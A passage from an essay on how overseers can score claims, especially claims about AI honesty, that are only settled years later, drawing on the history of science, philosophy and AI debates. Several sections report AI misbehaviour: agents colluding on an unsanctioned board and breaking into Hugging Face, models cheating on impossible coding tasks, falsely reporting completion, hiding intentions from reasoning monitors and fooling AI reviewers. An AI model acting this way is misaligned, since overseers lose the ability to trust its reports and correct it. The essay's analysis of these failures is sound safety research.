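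Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, tries to identify claims that will not be overturned by looking at the experts instead of the evidence. A claim is "future-proof" if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. According to Vickers, no claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned.

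The rule correctly excludes the view that continents stay put, which never had 95% support worldwide. The mistaken claim that humans have 48 chromosomes is a harder case because nearly all cell biologists accepted it. Vickers could answer that these biologists were too few or too alike, and that may be right. But strictly requiring diversity would also exclude most science before the mid-twentieth century, leaving mainly recent claims that have had little time to fail. Even if none of *n* independent claims has failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 claims.

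Even 3% would be far better than the record of single studies, so an overseer could reasonably accept a verdict that passed Vickers's test. But few new claims will pass it soon, and agreement is hard to measure. Coda Story reports that when Vickers tried out a survey of academics, a question about grass set off a debate about whether colour is an objective property, and the results were nearly worthless. The response rate was high, so a better question might have worked.

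### What survives when a concept goes

Scientists often keep part of a theory after they drop its main concept. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration of the ether. When light travelling through air hits a transparent material head-on, the reflected share is

((*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1))²,

where *n* is the material's refractive index, a measure of how strongly it bends light. For ordinary glass *n* is about 1.5, so each surface reflects 4%. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism led to the same equations, and physicists kept them when they gave up the ether. Anyone who had bet on 4% in 1825 would have won, whatever they believed about the ether.

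In 1900 the mathematician Henri Poincaré concluded from such cases that scientists discover real relations between things, even though their picture of the things themselves keeps changing. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 as structural realism. Other philosophers, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, hold that the parts of a theory that produced its successful predictions survive, whether or not those parts are equations.

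Kyle Stanford objects that this is too easy. Philosophers use today's theory to decide both which parts of the old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so the two answers will match whatever happened. Psillos replies that one can often identify the useful parts without knowing the later theory. For example, astronomers before Einstein had calculated how far the other planets' pull shifts the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Newton's law accounted for 531 arcseconds of this shift per century. The observed shift was about 43 arcseconds larger, so Einstein knew which part of Newton's success his theory had to reproduce and what it still had to explain.

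Psillos's reply works for Newton's theory, where astronomers could trace each number to the assumptions behind it. The reply is less convincing for phlogiston theory, because chemists derived few numbers from that theory.

A word can also survive a change of theory. On the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed, "electricity" means whatever causes the effects that led people to introduce the word, so people with very different theories of electricity can be talking about the same thing. Similarly, physicists still believe in atoms, although atoms turned out to be divisible. But nearly every effect has some cause, so by this standard "phlogiston" might refer to whatever makes things burn, and hardly any concept would count as abandoned.

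### Scoring a bet on phlogiston

Suppose in 1780 a chemist bets that lead calx, heated in "inflammable air", will take up phlogiston and turn back into lead. Joseph Priestley did this experiment about two years later. The calx turned into lead and the gas disappeared, which he took as strong support for phlogiston. Chemists now call the gas hydrogen and say it removed oxygen from the calx, forming water. Today we could score the bet in at least three ways.

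An overseer could mark the claim false because there is no phlogiston for the calx to take up. Bertrand Russell treated such sentences this way in 1905. On his analysis, "The present King of France is bald" is false because part of what it asserts is that France has a king. "Phlogiston has weight" and "Phlogiston is weightless" are then both false. This is reasonable logic, but it causes trouble when the overseer is scoring probabilities. Suppose one chemist gives "Phlogiston has weight" a probability of 70% and another gives it 30%. If the overseer marks the claim false and uses the logarithmic reward from *Future-as-Label*, the first chemist scores −1.20 and the second −0.36. If the overseer had written down "Phlogiston is weightless" instead, the two scores would be swapped, so which chemist scores higher depends only on how the claim is worded.

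The overseer could also declare the bet void, as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a race is cancelled. This follows P. F. Strawson, who replied to Russell in 1950 that when there is no king, the question of whether he is bald does not arise. Voiding the bet avoids the arbitrary reward, but it can also create bad incentives, and it gives the chemist no credit for correctly predicting that the calx would turn into lead.

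Finally, the overseer could translate the bet into modern terms. The result then depends on which one replaces "phlogiston". Taking up phlogiston could mean losing oxygen, which the calx did, or gaining electrons, which the lead in the calx did. But several chemists of the 1780s, including Richard Kirwan, identified phlogiston with inflammable air, now called hydrogen, and the lead did not absorb any.

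| How the overseer treats "phlogiston" | "The calx takes up phlogiston" | "Phlogiston has weight" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so claims about it are false | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nothing, so claims about it are void | No score | No score |
| A lack of oxygen | Right | Wrong |
| Electrons | Right | Right |
| Hydrogen | Wrong | Right |

The three translations produce three different sets of marks. Someone who knows modern chemistry could choose whichever translation made the old claim correct, which is Stanford's objection again. Translation is fair only if someone set the translation rule before the answer was known, and nobody in 1780 could have written a rule that mentioned electrons.

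If something turns out not to exist, the safest default is therefore to mark claims about its properties void. But the claim that phlogiston exists should be marked false, because whether it exists was a real question and Lavoisier's side answered it correctly.

The chemist could have avoided most of the problem by making two bets, one that the calx would turn into lead and another that it would do so by taking up phlogiston. The first would have been settled within two years, and it would still be right today. "Calx" and "inflammable air" are also old terms, but they are easy to translate because chemists in 1780 knew how to make both, the calx by heating lead in air and the gas by pouring acid on iron filings. An overseer could split the claim about honest successors in a similar way, recording exactly which tests the later models should pass as one claim and that they are honest as another.

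## Have disputes in philosophy and about AI been settled?

The claim about honest successors has two parts. An overseer can check whether the successors pass tests as soon as they exist. Checking whether they are honest is harder. Lying means saying something one believes is false, so someone has to decide what counts as a belief in a language model, which is a philosophical question. Someone also has to predict how the models will act in untried situations. A claim is conceptual if no available experiment or formal proof can decide it and people have to judge it by argument. Many claims about the safety of advanced AI are at least partly conceptual. For these, the record of philosophy and of past arguments about AI is probably a better guide than the record of liver medicine.

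### Eleven years of philosophers' opinions

In 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran a survey of 30 multiple-choice questions, such as whether there is a god and whether the mind is purely physical. It had 3,226 respondents according to PhilPapers, the online philosophy index that hosted it, but the main results come from 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47% of those invited. In 2020 they repeated the questions and added 70 new ones. They invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

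Some people answered both times. PhilPapers reports their answers separately, which removes the effect of younger philosophers replacing older ones:

| Answer, among people who took both surveys | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| There is an external world and we can know about it | 81.9% | 79.8% |
| There is no god | 78.6% | 77.2% |
| The mind is physical | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 60.8% | 62.0% |
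| There are moral facts | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| One should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | 74.8% | 67.4% |

Only the trolley answer moved much, and it moved away from the majority view. Across all 30 questions, most answers shifted by less than two points on the survey's measure of change. Bourget and Chalmers see this as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. But these are net changes, so they would be the same if a dozen people had given up physicalism and another dozen had adopted it.

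In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers lists eight of the survey's questions as clearly big, including those about god, free will, the mind and the basis of morality. At comparable departments, an average of 54.6% of respondents chose the most popular answer to each of these questions in 2009, and 54.5% did in 2020. The 2020 survey made it easier to give mixed answers, which lowers the second figure. Among people who chose exactly one of the listed answers, the average rose from 67% to 68%. There is little sign that philosophers are settling these questions, though eleven years is a short time in philosophy.

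The surveys measure philosophers' opinions only roughly. Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the answer options often overlapped or left positions out. In one case, the order of the questions also mattered. The share of philosophers who would divert the trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether they had already answered a similar question about pushing a man off a bridge. If an overseer used expert opinion as a label, the label would also reflect effects like this one.

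### Premises that opponents can deny

Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. He compares two lists. David Hilbert posed 23 problems for mathematics in 1900, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* appeared in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems. Chalmers acknowledges that two lists are thin evidence. A proper test would need surveys like his from 1809 and 1909, and matching ones for physics, chemistry and biology.

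Chalmers explains the difference by the consequences of rejecting an argument. A mathematician who denies an axiom, or a chemist who denies a well-repeated observation, loses the respect of colleagues. A philosopher can usually deny a premise without losing that respect. One well-known argument against physicalism concerns "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to us but without any experience. Roughly, the argument is that we can conceive of zombies, that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible, and that consciousness must therefore be something over and above the physical. In the 2020 survey, 16% of philosophers said zombies are inconceivable, 37% said they are conceivable but impossible, and 24% said they are possible. A physicalist can respectably reject either premise. Chalmers finds that such arguments mostly produce more sophisticated disagreement, because each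 side learns which extra commitments it needs.

Philosophers do better at ruling theories out. Chalmers's main example is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose you read the right time off a clock that, unknown to you, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you have good reason for it, but most people would not call it knowledge. Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, and Chalmers counts the definition's failure among the few points philosophers have converged on. Yet about 21% of those who saw the question in 2020 still chose justified true belief as their analysis of knowledge. Some may have read the option loosely, but the result is still far from the near-unanimity needed to call the question settled.

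The majority view can also depend on which experts are asked. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Believers may be more likely to enter the field, or studying the arguments may persuade people, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. An overseer who used majority expert opinion to label the claim that God exists would get opposite labels from the two groups.

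The most popular reply to Chalmers is that philosophy looks stuck because people stop counting questions as philosophy once they are solved. Newton called his physics "natural philosophy", and psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all split off later, once people had found reliable ways to answer their questions. A sample of old disputes that are still open has the same bias, which makes disputes seem to resolve more slowly than they do in general. If this bias fully explained why philosophy looks stuck, a claim that seems philosophical today might become an ordinary scientific one in time for an overseer to check it.

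Chalmers accepts part of this but has two objections. The first is that the new sciences often didn't answer the original question. Psychologists, for example, have learned a great deal about memory and perception without settling how the mind relates to the body. The second is that saying the hard questions are the ones that stayed in philosophy doesn't explain why they are hard. I think both objections are right, but the first matters more here, because a claim can become a subject of scientific study without being settled as it was originally worded.

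*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that some philosophers have responded more drastically, by retreating to the view that their questions have no true or false answers. If they are right about questions of honesty in machines, an overseer would be waiting for an answer that doesn't exist.

### A wager on consciousness

Consciousness is a good test of whether experiments can settle an old philosophical question. In June 1998, during a conference in Bremen, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of fine wine. According to New Scientist (2018), Koch bet that within 25 years someone would discover a specific signature of consciousness in the brain.

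Koch and Chalmers settled their bet about consciousness in New York in June 2023. According to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, the terms required the evidence to be "clear", and Koch conceded because it was not. He handed over the wine and offered the same bet for another 25 years, which Chalmers accepted. The wording made the bet easy to settle on time, since Chalmers could win if experts still disagreed. For the same reason, his win is weak evidence about which theory of consciousness is right.

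That evening researchers also presented the first results of a joint experiment by supporters of two rival theories. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect the relevant network to lie mainly at the back of the brain. The two camps and a group of neutral researchers agreed beforehand on the predictions and what would count as passing, and neutral teams then ran the experiment.

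Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the full results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients, with electrodes inside the skull. To find where the brain carried information about an image, they trained a program to tell faces from objects from brain signals alone, then tested it on signals recorded during a different task.

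| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of experience? | Best read from the back of the brain | Also readable from the prefrontal cortex | Faces and objects distinguishable in both; the direction a face was turned reliably readable only at the back |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it disappears | Lasting activity at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back; the predicted pair of bursts at none of 655 prefrontal ones |
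| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and image-specific areas, briefly | Neither pattern on the agreed measure; a different measure found brief links of both kinds |

More of integrated information theory's predictions held, but the lasting synchrony it predicted did not appear. That prediction was central because the theory identifies consciousness with the way a network is connected. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared. No burst appeared, although the electrodes were sensitive enough to detect such a pattern elsewhere in the brain. Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* calls the result "effectively a draw".

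This did not end the dispute. One reason is that Ferrante and colleagues could test each theory's predictions about where in the brain consciousness would be found but, as they had pointed out, could not directly test its mathematical or computational core. A theorist could therefore give up the location and keep the theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. In September 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, arguing that nobody could test its core claims with current technology. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), including Koch, set out a further test in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

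Agreeing on the rules in advance meant that nobody could dismiss the results as a hostile group's bad experiment. Joseph Weber and his critics, by contrast, argued for years over whose detectors worked. By 2025, an overseer who had recorded the claim "the prefrontal cortex will respond when the image disappears" would have had a fairly good answer, but one who had recorded "the workspace theory is true" would still have had none.

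### The perceptron

AI has also had a dispute that seemed settled. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify images. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. After each mistake it adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt made large claims for it, and other researchers, who wanted to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, thought the funding should go elsewhere.

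In 1969 two of these critics, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines cannot do. The simplest case has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ*, it would need

*w*₁ > *θ*, *w*₂ > *θ*, 0 ≤ *θ* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*, and 2*θ* is at least *θ* because *θ* is not negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions.

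A network with a second layer can do it easily. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and a third turns on when the first is on and the second is off. Nobody in 1969 had a good general method for training such networks, and Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be sterile, though they had not proved it.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). AI researchers later said that the book *Perceptrons* had proved neural networks to be a dead end. Olazaran found that people on both sides already knew about many of the limits of single-layer machines, and that their real disagreement was over whether multilayer ones were worth pursuing. The symbolic approach was producing results and attracting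 most of the funding, and researchers came to read the book's proofs as settling more than they did. A few groups kept working on neural networks. The dispute reopened in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a way to work out how much each weight in a multilayer network contributes to an error. Today's language models are multilayer networks trained with back-propagation.

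The theorems are still valid, but the conclusion people drew from them was later overturned. An overseer in 1975 would have found broad agreement that neural networks were a poor route to AI, and a famous proof that seemed to support it. The question would have looked settled unless the overseer had checked exactly what the proof covered.

### Explanation and intelligence

Later disputes in AI have been partly about what a word means, such as "explanation". Many language models use attention, a mechanism that gives each word of the input a weight when the model computes its output. Researchers have disagreed about whether these weights explain the output. For example, if a model calls a film review negative and gives "dull" the highest weight, they disagree about whether that shows "dull" was the reason. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that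 for many of their text classifiers they could find very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, published the same year, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input and left the rest of the model as it was. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different weights, the results varied between datasets. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

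More experiments alone could not have settled this dispute, because the two teams wanted different things from an explanation. An explanation can aim to be a faithful account of what the model computed, or a plausible one that helps a person understand it. Most interpretability researchers have since moved on to other tools, so the original question is no longer actively debated. The same difficulty is likely to return whenever someone claims to have found out why a model did something.

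The meaning of "intelligence" has changed even more. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, most people concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a general pattern in which the meaning of the term shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard.

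Nguyen also collects verdicts on recent language models. One group of researchers thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early form of general intelligence. Hinton thinks such models understand language much as people do, while Yann LeCun has said that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks they are judging different things, such as performance, planning or efficiency, and calling them all intelligence. That seems right, and it suggests naming the particular ability instead. But it can be reasonable to change the test for intelligence after a machine passes it. People may have learned from Deep Blue that chess was a bad test, in which case an overseer who held them to the 1958 definition would be enforcing a mistake.

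### What would change people's minds about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to make progress on such a dispute. Its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes bringing together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on short-range questions, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of reading and debate, neither group had changed its estimate much.

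The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point on average.

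Simple arithmetic shows why the sceptics were hard to move. Suppose someone puts the risk at *p* and the chance of some warning event at *q*. If they would raise their estimate to *p*₁ on seeing the event and change it to *p*₀ otherwise, consistency requires

*p* = *q* · *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *p*₀,

so *p*₁ can be at most *p*/*q*. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and gives the event a 10% chance cannot end above 1.2%. Only an event that the sceptic considers very unlikely could bring the two groups close together. This holds for anyone with consistent probabilities, so the small effect is not a sign of stubbornness.

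Something close to the warning event has since happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Patel and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, debated at length whether such behaviour would carry over to far more capable systems that might seize power. Both were discussing the same incident, but they disagreed about how much it showed.

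The two groups in the institute's study disagreed less about the long term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. These outcomes are broader than the earlier ones, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the dispute seems to be about how fast things will happen.

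### Does AI speed up its own development?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 about how fast AI would advance. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI, if it could improve its own design, might go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority within weeks or less. Hanson expected improvements to spread among many competing firms, partly because a capable system would need a vast stock of knowledge that no single project could gather.

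Yudkowsky and Hanson had not agreed on a test, and later evidence didn't provide one. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without studying human games and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a world-class player. Both men interpreted this result in defensible ways. Yudkowsky took it as support for his view, since a fairly simple design had needed so little human knowledge. Hanson replied that one board game is weak evidence about general ability.

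By 2026 people at least had data on AI doing AI research. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Weeks later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

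These statements may be compatible. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress if the remaining problems are getting harder. The speedup could also be too small to see. If the 12% of changes that needed no human had once taken 12% of everybody's working time and now took none, the work as a whole would go 1 / (1 − 0.12), or about 1.14, times as fast, a gain that could easily go unnoticed in an index that rises unevenly. To settle the question, people would first have to choose between measuring how much AI contributes and measuring how much faster capability grows.

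In the podcast episode, recorded before he changed his mind, Patel doubted that automated research would produce a sudden leap. He thought the need for computing power and data from human experts would hold it back, and he pointed out that AI systems had proved theorems but had not yet founded a new field of mathematics. Greenblatt answered that AI research is unusually easy for a model to practise, because it can run thousands of small experiments, see at once whether another model trains faster, and build each improvement on the last. His median date for the full automation of AI research was around 2031, and he expected perhaps four or five years' worth of progress in the following year.

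In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

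Patel's reversal shows that evidence can still change people's minds in this dispute, and quickly. But the proofs in mathematics were public, and Patel changed his view much more than Erdil did in response to them. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether skill in a field where a computer can check every answer carries over to fields where it can't. Unlike Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008, Patel, Greenblatt and Erdil have attached dates to their expectations, so some of them can be checked within a few years. Whether people accept the results will depend on what they agree to count as "better than any human expert", which no one has yet written down.

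## What goes wrong when AI claims are checked only years later?

Some claims are hard to check at first but become easier to check with time, as a reader argued in a comment on Redwood Research's essay about misaligned AI systems. Nobody can judge a strategy memo well on the day an AI writes it, but six months later its predictions have come true or failed. Forecasts and code can also be checked later, once the outcome is known or the code has been used. AI companies already get some of this feedback from users who complain weeks afterwards, and they could get more by having the model ask users to report back. But the commenter thought that even two years often wouldn't help in judging whether a research agenda is any good, because experts keep disagreeing.

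Six kinds of claim show how uneven this is:

| An AI claims that... | What would show whether it was right | When |
|---|---|---|
| A company will release a product by June | The event | By June |
| A training method lowers a model's deception score | Another run of the test | Hours to weeks |
| Its program works | Use, though a rare fault may stay hidden | Days to years |
| A company should delay a product | The results, though nobody sees what the other choice would have brought | Months to years |
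| A research agenda is promising | Mostly expert opinion | Years, or never |
| A future model will be honest | A lie that somebody catches | Perhaps soon if the claim is false, never if it is true |

Strategic advice is harder to check than the commenter suggested. A company that delays a product and does well might have done even better without the delay.

### Research that experiments can check

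In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Questions in ordinary science are vaguer, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but people can run another experiment or check the mathematics. People can do neither in conceptual research. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

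This distinction is about how work can be checked, whatever kind of thinking it took. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but other physicists could test its predictions. Timing also matters, because Carlsmith counts predictions about what AI systems can do in 2035 as conceptual. They will turn out right or wrong, but nobody can look up the answer when they have to judge the work. The commenter on Redwood's essay asked whether the answer ever arrives, which is what matters for training a later model. Carlsmith's version is more relevant to a company deciding whether to deploy a system next month.

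Alignment research includes both experiments that others can repeat and work that is mostly argument. In one such experiment, researchers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, and the model kept cheating but hid it. The original proposal to keep AI systems safe through debate was mostly argument. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the experimental work, and would then use it to improve how people judge the arguments. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce those results with the model's help.

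One objection is that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. Suppose two laboratories measure how quickly nerve cells take back a chemical messenger, and one gets 1 millisecond while the other gets 10. Repeating both experiments might only reproduce both numbers. Somebody has to realise that the first laboratory instead timed the messenger drifting out of the gap between the cells. Carlsmith's definition can accommodate this, since a further experiment could test that explanation once somebody suggests it.

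Omissions are harder to deal with. People can usually confirm a gap that an AI reviewer points out in a safety argument, but they have no similar way to confirm a report that nothing is missing.

### How a safety assessment can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues examine what happens when a developer relies on such work to decide whether to deploy a model. What they call an overall safety assessment estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that even if the AI agents doing the research aren't scheming, the agents could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, because it depends on tasks that lack clear success criteria and where human judgement is systematically flawed.

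One such task is to decide what a test shows about the behaviour people care about. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they test something else and judge how relevant the result is. Another task is to combine pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model would pass the tests as easily as an honest one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and an eleventh paper that relies on the same assumption would barely lower it.

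Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI research because agents make unfamiliar errors, share training data and produce far more work. They cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of them. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

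In an online reply to Bowkis and colleagues, a commenter argued that people would know AI research was unreliable and discount it. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of papers by humans, and the main harm would be slower progress, with less danger of false confidence. This seems right for careful readers, but they need to know roughly how much to discount, and a company in a hurry has a reason to discount too little. Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, pointed out that engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations a test has covered, which would make part of the judgement easier to supervise. The commenter accepted that this measurement would not show whether the test was relevant to alignment, or how to combine evidence that shares a flaw.

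There is also evidence that automation works well when a good test exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) monitored 1,601 runs of their automated researchers and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. They also chose problems with public benchmarks, partly because of the warning from Bowkis and colleagues. Their results therefore support automating work that has a benchmark, but don't answer the argument about tasks without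 one.

### Late verdicts and a growing backlog

Under the invented rates used earlier, experts settle 4% of open disputes a year and abandon 2%. If a developer replaces its model every six months, experts will settle only about 2% of a model's claims before it is replaced. The half-life of 11.6 years spans about 23 generations of models. The overseer can still add a claim and its late verdict to the training data for a newer model. But the verdict can't be used to correct the model that made the claim, and it is weak evidence of how far to trust a model built differently.

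Unchecked claims accumulate. Suppose the overseer records 1,200 claims a year. After five years there will be 6,000. Experts will have settled about 540 of them and abandoned about 270, leaving nearly 5,200 open. If the number of new claims doubled every year, the settled share would never rise above about 5%, because most of the claims would always be recent.

DeBardeleben (*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, 2026) expects AI to produce claims faster than scientists can validate them, and thinks this is already happening in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. The company says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came in a form that a computer can check, but claims in most other fields can't be put in such a form.

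DeBardeleben takes seriously the objection that more capable AI should also make checking easier. The objection holds for the part of checking that consists of reasoning, but reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

### Building on unchecked work

People and AI systems will use many claims before any verdict arrives. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is

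0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

For a chain of ten independent steps to be 90% reliable, each step would have to be about 99% reliable. Real steps are seldom independent. If all ten depend only on one assumption that is 90% likely to be true, then all ten are right 90% of the time. That is better than if each step had a separate 90% chance of being right, but when the assumption is false, all ten steps are wrong, and comparing them with each other won't expose the mistake.

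*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine AI agents on open research problems and reports that all 105 submissions were incomplete or fell short of the standard set by the scientists. The researchers audited 64 of the submissions and found that an early mistake could persist when an agent checked its own work too leniently and then relied on that check in later reviews, so required experiments stayed missing. Using a second AI as a reviewer helps only partly. Redwood Research describes write-ups that persuaded AI reviewers that a task had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

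The same thing could happen across a whole field. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if AI agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will pass into all the later research that tries to improve on it.

The models also form a chain, because each one helps to assess the next. The hope is that each model will be able to do the research needed to align a successor that is only slightly more capable. But smaller steps mean more of them, and ten steps that are each 99% reliable are together about as reliable as one step at 90%. At six months a step, ten steps would take five years, and by then experts would have settled only about 17% of the claims made at the start.

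### Early verdicts are a poor sample

The claims that experts settle first are mostly the easy ones. In the earlier example, where experts settle half of all disputes at a rate of 20% a year and the other half at 1%, about 95% of the disputes settled in the first year are the fast kind. If a model is right about 90% of the fast questions and 60% of the slow ones, 88% of its claims settled in the first year will be correct, although only 75% of all its claims are right.

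In an April 2026 essay, Redwood Research estimated about a 70% chance that the specific problems it described in AI behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. But it thought similar misbehaviour would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check. If so, the models' visible record will improve much faster than their work on the hard-to-check questions that matter most here.

A claim that a model is honest can be refuted but never confirmed. An overseer who scores only the claims that have been settled will therefore see only failures, while one who counts unrefuted claims as correct will reward every undetected lie.

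The world can also change before a claim is checked. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of loans with a formula called the Gaussian copula, which estimates how likely borrowers are to default together. One reply to Bowkis and colleagues points out that analysts had based these estimates on years in which house prices had only risen. When prices fell, many loans failed at once. An overseer who had checked the estimates every year until 2006 would probably have grown more confident in them each year.

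Acting on a claim can also prevent it from being checked. If a developer cancels a new model because of a warning that it is dangerous, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. And experts may abandon a question without settling it.

### Claims that nobody can catch out

A model can learn to please its overseer in ways that make it less useful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to advise shoppers. Another language model played the customer, decided what to buy and rated the advice. Only the adviser could see a table of three products and their features. The measure of real usefulness was −1 if the customer bought something that lacked a required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the customer bought a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

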